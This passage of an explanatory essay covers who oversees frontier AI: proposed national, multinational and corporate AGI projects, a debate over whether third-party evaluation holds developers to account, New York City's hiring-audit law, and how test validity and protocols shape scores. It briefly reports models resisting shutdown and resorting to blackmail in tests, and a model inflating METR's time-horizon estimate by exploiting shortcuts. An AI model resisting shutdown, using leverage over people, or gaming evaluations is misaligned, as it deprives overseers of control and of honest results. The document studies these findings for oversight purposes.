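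*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) describes a more open laboratory for Europe and partners such as Britain and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years and would compete with the American companies. Its main board would have one political representative from each country, with votes weighted partly by each country's investment. The board would appoint the director, receive quarterly reports and approve major decisions about expanding projects or sharing the results, but would stay out of daily management.

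The laboratory would have two advisory boards of experts. One would audit the laboratory's most important strategic decisions, without any influence from managers, and publish parts of its findings. The other would advise on releasing models and check that staff followed the safety rules. The published findings are the most useful feature for outsiders, because they would include criticism that managers hadn't approved.

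The main board would have no formal external oversight. Petropoulos and colleagues say only that it should serve the citizens of all the member countries. A Dutch voter who objected to a decision would have to persuade the Dutch government, whose representative would then have to persuade the other representatives. Weighted voting would make this even harder for people in small countries.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a laboratory for countries that are strong in AI research but can't match the United States or China alone. Its 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Member states would supervise the laboratory's appointed leaders, who would have considerable freedom to act. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

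Abecassis and colleagues argue that governments with different interests would find it harder to withhold the technology than a single government would. Bad test results might also be harder to withhold in a multinational project than in a national one, because a member country that had voted against a release would have a reason to publicise them.

Europe has not built such a laboratory. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Irgens and Hoos complain that the Commission has applied the term "CERN for AI" to much less ambitious initiatives. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind *Building CERN for AI*, hopes that RAISE, an EU programme for AI in science, could become the research hub of such a laboratory.

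### A single regulated company

Bostrom would keep AGI development in private hands but let people all over the world buy shares in it. He calls this "basically the status quo", or at least roughly similar to it. The model works with one company or several, and he doesn't say which is better. In the single-company version, the US government could help "AGI Corp" pull ahead with subsidies and with regulations that hinder its competitors, and could let it buy those competitors.

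Individuals, pension funds, charities and governments could all buy shares in the company, including governments that regard the United States as a rival. Any one country might be limited to about 20 per cent. Bostrom hopes that foreign powers with a stake in the company would feel less need to race against or sabotage it.

The company could issue three classes of shares, all entitled to profits but carrying 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class. The other two might be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI, with the most powerful shares going to founders and other key parties. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration, but under such a scheme control could diverge widely from ownership. If the public held a million ordinary shares and the founders held a thousand of the most powerful ones, the founders would own about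 0.1 per cent of the company and have half the votes.

As host, the US government could block a product, stop the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards, and vet technical staff. Because regulations take a long time to write, it might also place officials inside the company. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make this promise credible, the company could put some of its data centres abroad and give other countries digital keys, so that two-thirds of those countries acting together could shut down its data centres in the United States.

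Ordinary people could vote, protest, lobby their governments, boycott the company or refuse to work for it. Those with savings could also buy shares, and a charity or pension fund could vote as a shareholder on behalf of people who couldn't afford them.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

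The comparison is fair for profits but less convincing for control, because it is based on shares rather than votes, and the special share classes could make votes far more unequal. It also leaves out who would lose influence. A Kenyan with some savings would have more influence than under a national project, but an American with no savings would have less, because elections give everyone one vote.

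More seriously, the design gives powerful people a financial reason to protect the company. Bostrom wants this because it would discourage a government from seizing it, but investors who would resist a seizure might also resist an expensive safety pause. The regulator's judgement could suffer too, since the government might own shares and would have helped remove the company's competitors.

### What outsiders could do under each form

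The table compares Hastings-Woodhouse's national project, the European laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose, and Bostrom's single company.

| | National project | International laboratory | Single company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders get information? | Redacted reports by an inspector general | Parts of internal audits; public safety assessments | What regulators and stock exchanges require |
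| Can they ask questions? | Congress can; citizens have no right to an answer | Member governments can | Shareholders and regulators can |
| Can they pass judgement? | Through experts whom the Senate confirms | Through their government's representative | By voting their shares, or through the host government |
| Can consequences follow? | The board or the President can halt the work | The main board can replace the director or refuse to expand a project | The government can block a product; shareholders can vote against the directors |
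| Does outside testing have a place? | No regular role | No regular role | Left to government rules |

In all three designs, members of the public act mostly through someone else, and none guarantees that an independent organisation can test a model and publish what it finds. Hastings-Woodhouse instead suggests recruiting outside experts to the board from organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. That would improve the board, but those experts would no longer be outsiders, and the field is so small that few others might be left to check their work.

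Outside testing would be fairly easy to add. A national project could embed outside evaluators who have security clearances and the right to publish their overall verdict. In an international laboratory, each member's testing institute could examine the models separately and report any disagreement. Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory they propose to have the kind of safety framework that the EU's code of practice requires. If it also followed the rest of the code, it would usually have to bring in external evaluators.

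People could test AGI Corp's products with an ordinary account, as volunteers and charities do with today's chatbots, but a national project might never release anything for the public to test.

### Secrecy, and the case against it

Critics of central projects fear that a government would hide the most important technology from the people it affects. Supporters have a serious reason for some secrecy. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND Corporation research finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their model weights. The design therefore relies on a few people with full access to judge the project on everyone else's behalf.

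Petropoulos and colleagues go further and would make secrecy the exception. A team that hid information without a clear security reason could lose its programme. The laboratory would protect whistleblowers and tell the public what its models could do and what goals they had, even during training. This is the best answer supporters have given, but Petropoulos and colleagues also expect that more dangerous models could require wider security clearances and more centralised control. The laboratory might therefore become less open just as the public had more reason to worry.

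Bostrom argues that a company is part of civil society and therefore more transparent than a project run by "the security state". Listed companies do have to disclose a good deal, but he also suggests that AGI Corp could list its shares in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimise disclosure. Even strict stock-exchange rules mainly protect investors, who may not need to know how a model did on a safety test.

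*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay published by the AI Futures Project, argues that secrecy increases both the danger of people losing control of AGI and the danger of a few people gaining too much power through it. Both claims are plausible. When only a small team can see the evidence that a model is safe, fewer people can notice a mistake. If nobody outside the project knows what the model can do, neither legislators nor voters can object to how its owners use it.

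The usual reply is that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. The essay's author used to believe this, but now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway. China would probably find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. The Manhattan Project, the essay points out, stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. (According to Bostrom, a handful of congressional leaders did know about it, but very little.)

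This argument is strong for a project's existence, its models' abilities and its safety results. It is much weaker for model weights and training methods, which a rival could use directly. A project could announce that a model had failed a safety test, and what the board had decided to do about it, without revealing how to build the model. It would also risk less by doing so than a company does today, because no domestic competitor could take advantage of the news.

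## The view that evaluation does not hold developers to account

Some sceptics doubt that testing frontier models achieves much, because a developer can read a worrying report and carry on as before. Supporters of the other positions mostly assume that testing is useful and argue about who should do it.

Gabriel Alfour goes further and argues that outside evaluation does more harm than good. He advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wants funders to stop supporting evaluation and thinks it might be better to end it altogether. He mainly criticises organisations that test models with the developers' cooperation, such as Apollo Research, METR and Britain's AISI.

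### Alfour's three premises

Alfour's first premise is that nobody is required to act on a warning. Apollo Research once published an account of how its work was supposed to make AI safer. Apollo assumed that regulations would require independent audits and require action when an audit found something worrying. Alfour says no such regulations exist. As far as he knows, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to do anything.

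Even a law against releasing dangerous models would apply too late if a model could do serious harm during training or internal use. Alfour concludes that evaluators depend on other people to pass the laws that would make their work useful. He also thinks evaluation has drawn money and attention away from the effort to pass them.

The second premise is that evaluators depend on the companies they test. A company decides whether they get access, when they get it, and what they must keep confidential. Insiders have told Alfour that they can't criticise the companies in public without risking that access. He also cites an interview in which METR's chief executive said that its work up to then didn't amount to meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left METR without formal permission to raise the alarm. Money can create a further tie, since some developers fund organisations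 that help to evaluate their models, according to *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*

Some evaluators also have personal ties to developers. METR's chief executive used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Alfour worries that people who share friends, career prospects and a general outlook with the industry will test for the same dangers as the developers and overlook the same ones, though he doesn't object to an evaluator hiring a few people from the industry.

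The third premise concerns the burden of proof. In 2023 leading AI researchers warned that AI might cause human extinction. Alfour argues that when experts seriously disagree about whether a project could kill everyone, the people running it should have to prove that it won't. Evaluation reverses this burden, because the company may go ahead unless somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators also can't prove that a model is safe. AISI says that its tests aren't comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to designate any system as safe.

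These premises are largely separate. A law that made developers fix whatever evaluators found would address the first, but evaluators might still be too friendly with the companies, and critics would still have to find the danger before anyone had to act.

ControlAI, however, uses results from model testing in its own campaigning. Alfour says that the group now tends to cite a report by the research organisation Palisade on AI systems resisting shutdown, and Anthropic's results on models resorting to blackmail. He evidently thinks that some test results help to persuade the public, so he objects mostly to the evaluators' relationship with the companies and to what the evaluators don't say about extinction.

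### Replies to the argument

In the long online argument that followed Alfour's essay, one reader listed existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and others in Texas and South Korea, and added that evaluators had often helped to get such laws passed. Alfour's claim that there is no such regulation is certainly too strong now that the EU can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But California's law mainly requires developers to publish and report information, which is much weaker than requiring them to act on a bad result.

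Other readers thought that Alfour had the order of events wrong. They argued that legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run, whereas if evaluators and their methods already exist, a law only has to make voluntary testing compulsory. This seems right, and Alfour gives little evidence that evaluation has held up legislation. Some of the money spent on evaluation would presumably have gone to other technical research instead of to political campaigns.

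A reader replied that evaluators didn't put the burden of proof on the public. In Britain and America, a new technology is generally legal until legislators restrict it, so critics of AI had to make their case long before METR existed. Drug companies once had the same freedom. The United States did not require them to prove that new drugs were both safe and effective until 1962, when it built on earlier laws after a disaster caused a public outcry.

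That is a fair defence of the evaluators, but a reassuring test result can still do some harm. Another reader worried that telling politicians "this model can't cause that catastrophe yet" makes them complacent, even when the statement is true. The risk is greatest when politicians don't know how quickly models are improving.

Shifting the burden of proof to developers would also create more work for evaluators. Developers would need tests to prove their models safe, and regulators would need somebody to check those tests. Only a rule that did not depend on what models can do, such as a fixed limit on computing power, would avoid this.

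The replies on independence were more divided. One reader compared evaluators with financial regulators, who often come from banks because few other people understand banking. This reader wanted critics to point to particular bad decisions instead of people's former employers, but thought the fear of losing access was a better criticism. Alfour answered that people in the industry hide so much that outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence such as personal ties. Those ties can't show that any given report was too lenient, but they are a good reason to want some evaluators from outside this social circle, as another reader suggested. The evaluators accept part of the criticism, since the AI Evaluator Forum says that embedded evaluators need "robust protections against interference from the evaluated companies".

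In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, David Manheim defends evaluation more generally, without mentioning Alfour. He admits that scores are hard to interpret. Developers train models on old test questions, small changes in the setup alter the results, and it may be unclear whether 90 per cent is excellent or merely good. But he thinks ignoring the tests is as foolish as trusting them. Policymakers will make decisions about AI anyway, and they can learn something even from a poor evaluation if they understand what it measured.

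Manheim also concedes that information which changes nobody's behaviour is "in a formal sense valueless", which brings him close to Alfour's first premise. The formal sense comes from decision theory, where the value of information is how much it improves the decision.

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would do $100 million of damage, and a repair costs $10 million. Without a test, launching the model unrepaired has an expected loss of $5 million, less than the cost of the repair, so it makes sense to launch. A perfect test would let the developer make the repair only when the flaw was there, at an expected cost of $0.5 million. The test is therefore worth $4.5 million. But if the developer will launch the model unrepaired whatever the result, the expected loss is still $5 million and the test is worth nothing. This could easily happen if other people suffer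 the damage and the developer pays for the repair.

Manheim proposes deciding in advance what a result will lead to, through company policies or legal requirements. He thinks this is slowly happening. A result that the developer ignores may still be useful to someone else, such as a hospital choosing a chatbot or a legislator drafting a bill. Alfour and Manheim agree that tests need consequences, but differ over whether to keep testing while the consequences are weak.

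### What happened to 1,120 findings

Alfour relied on his own impression of how companies respond. The best evidence is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published in November 2026. Casper is not an opponent of evaluation, and has also co-written several proposals for deeper auditing.

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, and the researchers classed 211 of them as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers had set criteria for significant risk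 in advance, and 179 of the adverse findings met them.

They next looked for evidence that the company had acted on each significant finding. A response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and say explicitly that it was responding to the finding. The researchers also asked whether the response was proportionate to the risk.

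| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| All findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| With a specific, proportionate and attributed response | 25 | 14% of significant-risk findings |
| Without one | 154 | 86% of significant-risk findings |

This definition is demanding, and Microsoft's vague statement about improving Copilot's election answers would not meet it. The 154 may therefore include some vague or inadequate responses as well as silence.

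The researchers used the developers' own frameworks, which made the result harder for companies to dismiss because it concerned broadly the kinds of danger they had said they cared about. This choice probably excludes many everyday harms, such as wrong doses of medicine, so the figures are little evidence of how companies respond to a patients' association.

Governments did little with the findings either. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 per cent, but only one case involved binding action. Alfour knew of no such case. Uptake without binding action can still matter, for example by leading legislators to write a better bill, but it leaves the developer free to ignore the problem in the meantime.

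The study also covers a period when responding was mostly voluntary for developers. The last reports in its sample date from August 2026, the month the EU gained the power to enforce the AI Act against them. Repeating the study in 2028 would be a good test of whether the new laws have made a difference.

### What a company's silence can mean

The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that companies consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. The 86 per cent figure is not the share of dangers that companies ignored.

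A company that says nothing about a flaw may have done nothing, or it may have fixed the flaw and kept quiet because describing the repair would help attackers or because its lawyers feared that it would look like an admission of fault. It may also have included the fix in a general update without crediting the evaluator, or have already known about the problem.

Any estimate of how many problems the companies fixed depends on how often they announce and attribute a fix. The 25 documented responses imply about 50 fixes, or 28 per cent of the 179 findings, if companies do so half the time, and about 125 fixes, or 70 per cent, if they do so a fifth of the time. For the companies to have dealt with most of the findings, they must have publicly attributed fewer than about three in ten of their fixes. That is entirely possible in an industry this secretive, but nobody has shown it.

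The sample could also make companies look worse than they are. If an evaluator finds a fault before launch and the developer fixes it, they might not publish anything about it, so the sample would miss some of the best responses. But it would also miss some of the worst cases if contracts let developers suppress adverse findings.

To tell quiet repairs from inaction, outsiders would need records that companies rarely publish. The most basic is a dated log of when the company received each finding, who decided what to do, and what changed. A confidential log would be enough if an auditor could read it and publish the totals.

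The evaluator would then need to retest the model with the old questions and some new ones, because a developer can make a model refuse the exact request in a report without fixing the underlying weakness. If the model passes the old questions but fails similar new ones, the repair was superficial.

Even when a reported flaw is fixed, the report may not have caused the fix. Suppose that after six months, 60 out of 100 reported flaws have disappeared, but so have 50 out of 100 similar flaws that nobody reported, because newer models replaced the old ones. The reports would then account for only about 10 of the 60. Researchers could make this comparison by delaying some of their reports at random, though it would be irresponsible to delay reporting a dangerous flaw.

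Some of this uncertainty matters less for accountability than for safety, because secret repairs protect users but outsiders cannot judge them. The study is strong evidence for the sceptics' view that evaluation does not hold developers to account.

### What other industries do after an inspection

The Belfer Center researchers also compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI companies might respond more consistently if formal mechanisms existed for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. AI evaluators have at least partial access in many cases, but the other four mechanisms, which apply after a finding, are mostly missing.

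The earlier example of medicine doses, in which 6 per cent of the answers through the bare interface were dangerous, shows what each step would add. A duty to respond would require the developer to say by a fixed date what it was going to do, or why it thought the tester was wrong. Remediation means changing the interface or restricting access to it. For verification, the tester or a regulator would put fresh questions to the repaired version and check that the rate of dangerous answers had fallen below the 1 per cent limit. Follow-up means checking again later, since the next model might have the same fault.

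A body can have a right to an answer without the power to give orders. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can only recommend changes, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply formally to its recommendations within 90 days. A similar duty would be a modest demand of an AI company. It would have produced a public record for all 179 findings, including those the company disputed, and removed most of the doubt about what the company's silence meant.

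Charnock and colleagues point out that a detailed original report is more useful than a summary for judging whether a company's proposed action is adequate. For example, a promise to "strengthen monitoring" may sound adequate to a reader who does not know that the monitor failed because of one particular setting.

Someone also has to track whether the company fixes the problems an evaluation finds. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving this role to the public body that supervises private verifiers. That body would receive the full report and record, including confidential material, so that it could hold the company to any corrective action. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. This would work better for outsiders if the statement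 were updated some months later to show whether the company had fixed the problem.

The comparison with older industries has limits. An approved drug stays the same for years, while chatbots change often, so verification would have to be much quicker and more frequent. Regulators in older industries also have legal powers. Copying their paperwork without those powers would mainly produce a better record of companies declining to act, although journalists and legislators could still use that record.

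### An audit law that changed little: New York City

Making audits compulsory doesn't guarantee any of these later steps. New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and, after two delays, began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software, and it covers the tools employers use to screen job applicants and choose people for promotion.

An employer covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year, post the audit results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses such a tool. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, according to a rule of thumb in American employment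 law.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to do anything when an audit finds a disparity. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.7 and go on using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others. The hope was that applicants would read the audits and avoid unfair employers, who would then choose better software.

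For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 per cent).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have sent their notices by email. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or have decided not to publish an embarrassing audit. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", where the public can see who has complied but not who has failed to. The Belfer Center researchers face the same difficulty with companies that say nothing.

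The uncertainty came mainly from the law's scope. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's decision. Suppose two firms buy the same software to score applicants. The first gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, and the CV and interview 30 per cent each. The second gives the score 30 per cent, the CV 30 per cent and the interview 40 per cent. Only the first firm needs an audit, although a rejected applicant could not tell the two apart.

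Each employer decided for itself whether the law covered its tool, and outsiders had no formal way to challenge the decision. Employers also had a financial reason to decide that it didn't. The study puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may mean that most of the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results found a reason not to publish. The Center for Democracy and Technology concludes that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

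The published audits were not much use to applicants either. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, says that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them. The city kept no central collection of audits. Applicants who suspected a violation could complain to the city, but this law gave them no right to sue.

Enforcement was weak even when employers did publish something. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review in which New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". The city agency responsible for the law had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per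 cent never reached the agency.

The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to handle complaints better. It also has a new commissioner, more staff and more money. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect the agency to enforce more aggressively in general. The hiring law may therefore work better in future, but it doesn't require anyone to repair biased tools, so the agency can't use it to enforce repairs.

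The new laws on frontier AI avoid some of the city's mistakes. There are only a few frontier developers, and the EU and New York State decide which ones to cover partly by computing power or revenue, which a company can't easily reinterpret. But developers still have discretion elsewhere, such as in the exceptions to external evaluation in the EU's code of practice. If no external evaluation is published, the public may be unable to tell whether a developer has broken the code or used an exception.

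## Whether common tests measure what the public needs to know

New York City's hiring law specified exactly how auditors had to calculate a tool's impact ratio, but that ratio leaves out much of what an applicant would want to know. A tool that picked candidates by lottery would have an almost perfect impact ratio, because it would select men and women at about the same rate, yet it would ignore their qualifications. Similarly, everyone may run a common test of a frontier model in the same way and get the same score, but that score may still be a poor measure of what worries people.

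Auditors, governments and supporters of open testing would also include different things in a common test, and a bad test would undermine all three groups.

### Who writes the standards

The EU's AI Act calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" without saying what they are. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that American agencies don't prescribe a method either, so developers and whoever writes the standards have to choose one.

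In Europe, much of this work falls to JTC 21, a committee that two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. It is writing standards for "high-risk" uses of AI, in areas such as education and the workplace, rather than for frontier models as such. But it is a useful example of who takes part when Europe turns a broad legal duty into detailed requirements. Once the European Commission approves one of these standards, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the matching part of the AI Act.

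*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who said online that they were involved in the committee.

| Whom they represented | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

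Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) also reports that experts representing corporate interests made up 56 per cent of the national AI standards committee in France, 50 per cent in the UK and 58 per cent in the Netherlands.

The count of 143 misses anyone who doesn't mention the committee online. In its reply to the campaigners, the European Commission (2025) put the membership at more than 200 experts. It agreed that industry was still the majority and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. In February 2026, however, the Commission wrote that it had no official figures, but that a survey launched in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

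That total doesn't show how many came from civil society. Also, a freelance consultant might count as an independent in the survey but as a business representative in the campaigners' figures. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the survey results require a login and the official member list doesn't include employers.

Counting participants probably understates the advantage of a multinational company. A company with branches in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries made very similar points in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. Companies that already have an internal policy on a subject can also offer it as a first draft.

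Civil society has some influence. The consumer body ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group on making the committee more inclusive. But EU grants for all their standards work, not just AI, average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. Taking part is expensive, and the plenary is only part of it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that around 200 people registered for the four-day plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025.

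Delays have made it harder for newcomers to take part in drafting standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of "already-active experts" would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups received them for final comments. This is a sensible way to meet a deadline, but it favours organisations that could already afford to be active.

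Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the public couldn't see the committee's agendas, minutes or membership. The Ombudsman closed the case in November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission, but called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply.

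The main international bodies, ISO and IEC, also work through national standards organisations. Some European civil-society groups have liaison status with them, which lets the groups contribute but not vote. International standards matter in Europe because global companies want European standards to stay as close to them as possible, according to the chair of JTC 21. The Commission has resisted this at least once, rejecting an ISO/IEC standard on managing AI as a way to meet one of the Act's requirements because the standard and the Act defined "risk" in fundamentally different ways.

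### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

The tests that most influence developers' release decisions concern disasters. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* gives examples, such as tests of whether a model can answer questions about making biological agents, break into computer systems, copy itself across the internet or resist being shut down.

Critics want more attention to ordinary use. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that static benchmarks and short tests reveal little about how a system performs in the real world or affects different groups. Corporate Europe Observatory points to the Netherlands, the UK and Australia, where biased algorithms led to thousands of people being falsely accused of benefit fraud. Those algorithms weren't frontier models, but a benefits agency could use a frontier model to build a similar system, and testing whether the model could help someone make biological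 weapons wouldn't reveal the bias.

Governments still have good reason to prioritise catastrophic risks in their testing, partly because there is no long record of past catastrophes to learn from, as there is with car crashes. But everyday harms get the weakest enforcement when testing for them is left to volunteers.

The dispute is partly about money and staff, and different testers could cover different harms. A common test becomes misleading when a company says its model "passed safety testing" and readers assume the testing covered both kinds of harm.

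Even when people agree on what to test, someone must decide how much harm is too much. Engineers can work out how to measure the share of dangerous answers about medicines, but they have no special authority to decide that 1 per cent is acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that neither the AI Act nor the technical standards were likely to answer legal and political questions like this. Standards bodies often avoid them by prescribing steps instead of results. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standards work, warned that a company could take every prescribed step against bias and "the harm may still be there".

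Civil society's small share of the seats matters most in decisions about how many errors the public should tolerate. A consumer group has as much right as a software company to an opinion on that, even if it may have little to add on how to calculate an error rate.

### Whether the score supports the claim

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support what people conclude from a test score. A test can therefore be valid for one claim and not for another. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, summarise for policymakers their longer paper, *Measurement to Meaning*. They recommend asking what someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the evidence supports the claim. They then distinguish five kinds of validity, which the hypothetical test of 500 questions about medicine doses can illustrate:

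- *Content validity*: the test covers all the relevant cases. Questions only about adults would leave out the parents of sick children.
- *Criterion validity*: the results agree with a trusted measure. Experienced pharmacists could grade a sample of the same answers.
- *Construct validity*: the test measures the quality it is meant to measure. A model might do well on a multiple-choice version because it is good at ruling out unlikely options.
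- *External validity*: as the proposed European taskforce also wanted, the result holds outside the test. A model that answers neat exam questions correctly might misunderstand a frightened parent's message in Spanish.
- *Consequential validity*: the test takes account of what happens when people use the score. A clinic might trust a high average and give the chatbot to the very patients it serves worst.

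Salaudeen and colleagues applied these criteria to GPQA, a respected benchmark of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates answer 65 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers concluded that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those subjects. A claim about specialised science in general would need more evidence, such as results in medicine and engineering and on questions that are not multiple-choice. They also found that the score gives little support to claims about general reasoning, which some developers have made.

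The paper describes its ratings as subjective, and another team might be more generous, but its main proposal doesn't depend on them. It calls for companies to state, before they put an AI system into an area such as health care, which claim each evaluation supports and why the evaluation is valid evidence for that claim. This would help outsiders because, even without access to the model, a doctor can often see that a test leaves out children.

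No test covers everything, so the best response to a gap is often to make a narrower claim. As Manheim argues, a score can roughly indicate which of two models is more capable even when it indicates little about how capable either is.

### Two models and 100 tasks

Even a rough comparison can go wrong. Suppose an institute gives Model A and Model B the same 100 tasks, with one try at each, and A passes 40 while B passes 52. A newspaper would probably report that Model B is better.

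If the institute had used a different 100 tasks of the same kind, both scores would have been slightly different. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For one score it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share of tasks passed and *n* is the number of tasks. This comes to about 5 percentage points for each model. To get the standard error of the gap, the institute squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root:

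√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.52 × 0.48/100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points

The 12-point gap is therefore only about 1.7 standard errors. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 9 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5 per cent, so chance could explain the result. With 400 tasks and the same percentages, the standard error would be 3.5 points, and a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

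The institute could also learn more from the original 100 tasks by comparing the models task by task. If Model B passed all 40 tasks that Model A passed and 12 others, the models would have differed only on those 12. If the models were equally capable, that would be as unlikely as a coin landing the same way 12 times in a row. But if 19 tasks were passed only by Model A and 31 only by Model B, the evidence that Model B is better would be much weaker. The totals are the same in both cases, so a standard should require testers to publish the result for each task, even if the tasks themselves have to stay secret.

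The number of tries allowed can affect test results more than the difference between the models. If Model A has a 40 per cent chance of success on each independent try at a task, its chance of failing all three of three tries is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, so it passes at least once about 78 per cent of the time.

| Rule for passing a task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Succeed on a single try | 40% | 52% |
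| Succeed at least once in three tries | 78% | 89% |
| Succeed on all three tries | 6% | 14% |

Real models tend to pass the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones on each try, so extra tries usually help less than this. Still, a company that gave Model A three tries could advertise a score far above the 52 per cent that a rival reported for Model B.

How a test should treat repeated tries depends on the danger. A criminal who can check whether a cyberattack has worked needs only one success, so a test of hacking should allow many tries. A parent who asks about a dose will probably ask once, and a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm, so a test of medical advice should report how often the model gets every try right.

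### What a standard has to fix

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) explains how other parts of the procedure change a score. One of the most important is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. Another is the budget, the amount of text the model can process. In a hacking test by Britain's AISI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) improved a model's performance by up to 59 per cent. The score was still rising at the largest budget, so it was a minimum estimate of what the model could do.

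El Filali and Bedar note that a model may do much worse if the tester formats a question differently from the model's training text. Using another AI model to grade the answers also brings that model's biases into the score.

So a standard that lets outsiders compare results has to fix, or at least require testers to report:

- the claim that the test is meant to support
- the tasks, including their number, version and languages
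- the exact system, including the model version, harness, tools and safety filters
- the budget, including the number of tries, the time and the cost
- the scoring rules, including how to treat refusals, cheating and faulty tasks
- the uncertainty, and the result for each task

Cheating by models can greatly change the results of some tests. METR measures a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task it can complete, judged by how long the task would take a person. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and when METR stopped counting those passes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Two honest testers could have published either figure, depending on whether they counted those passes.

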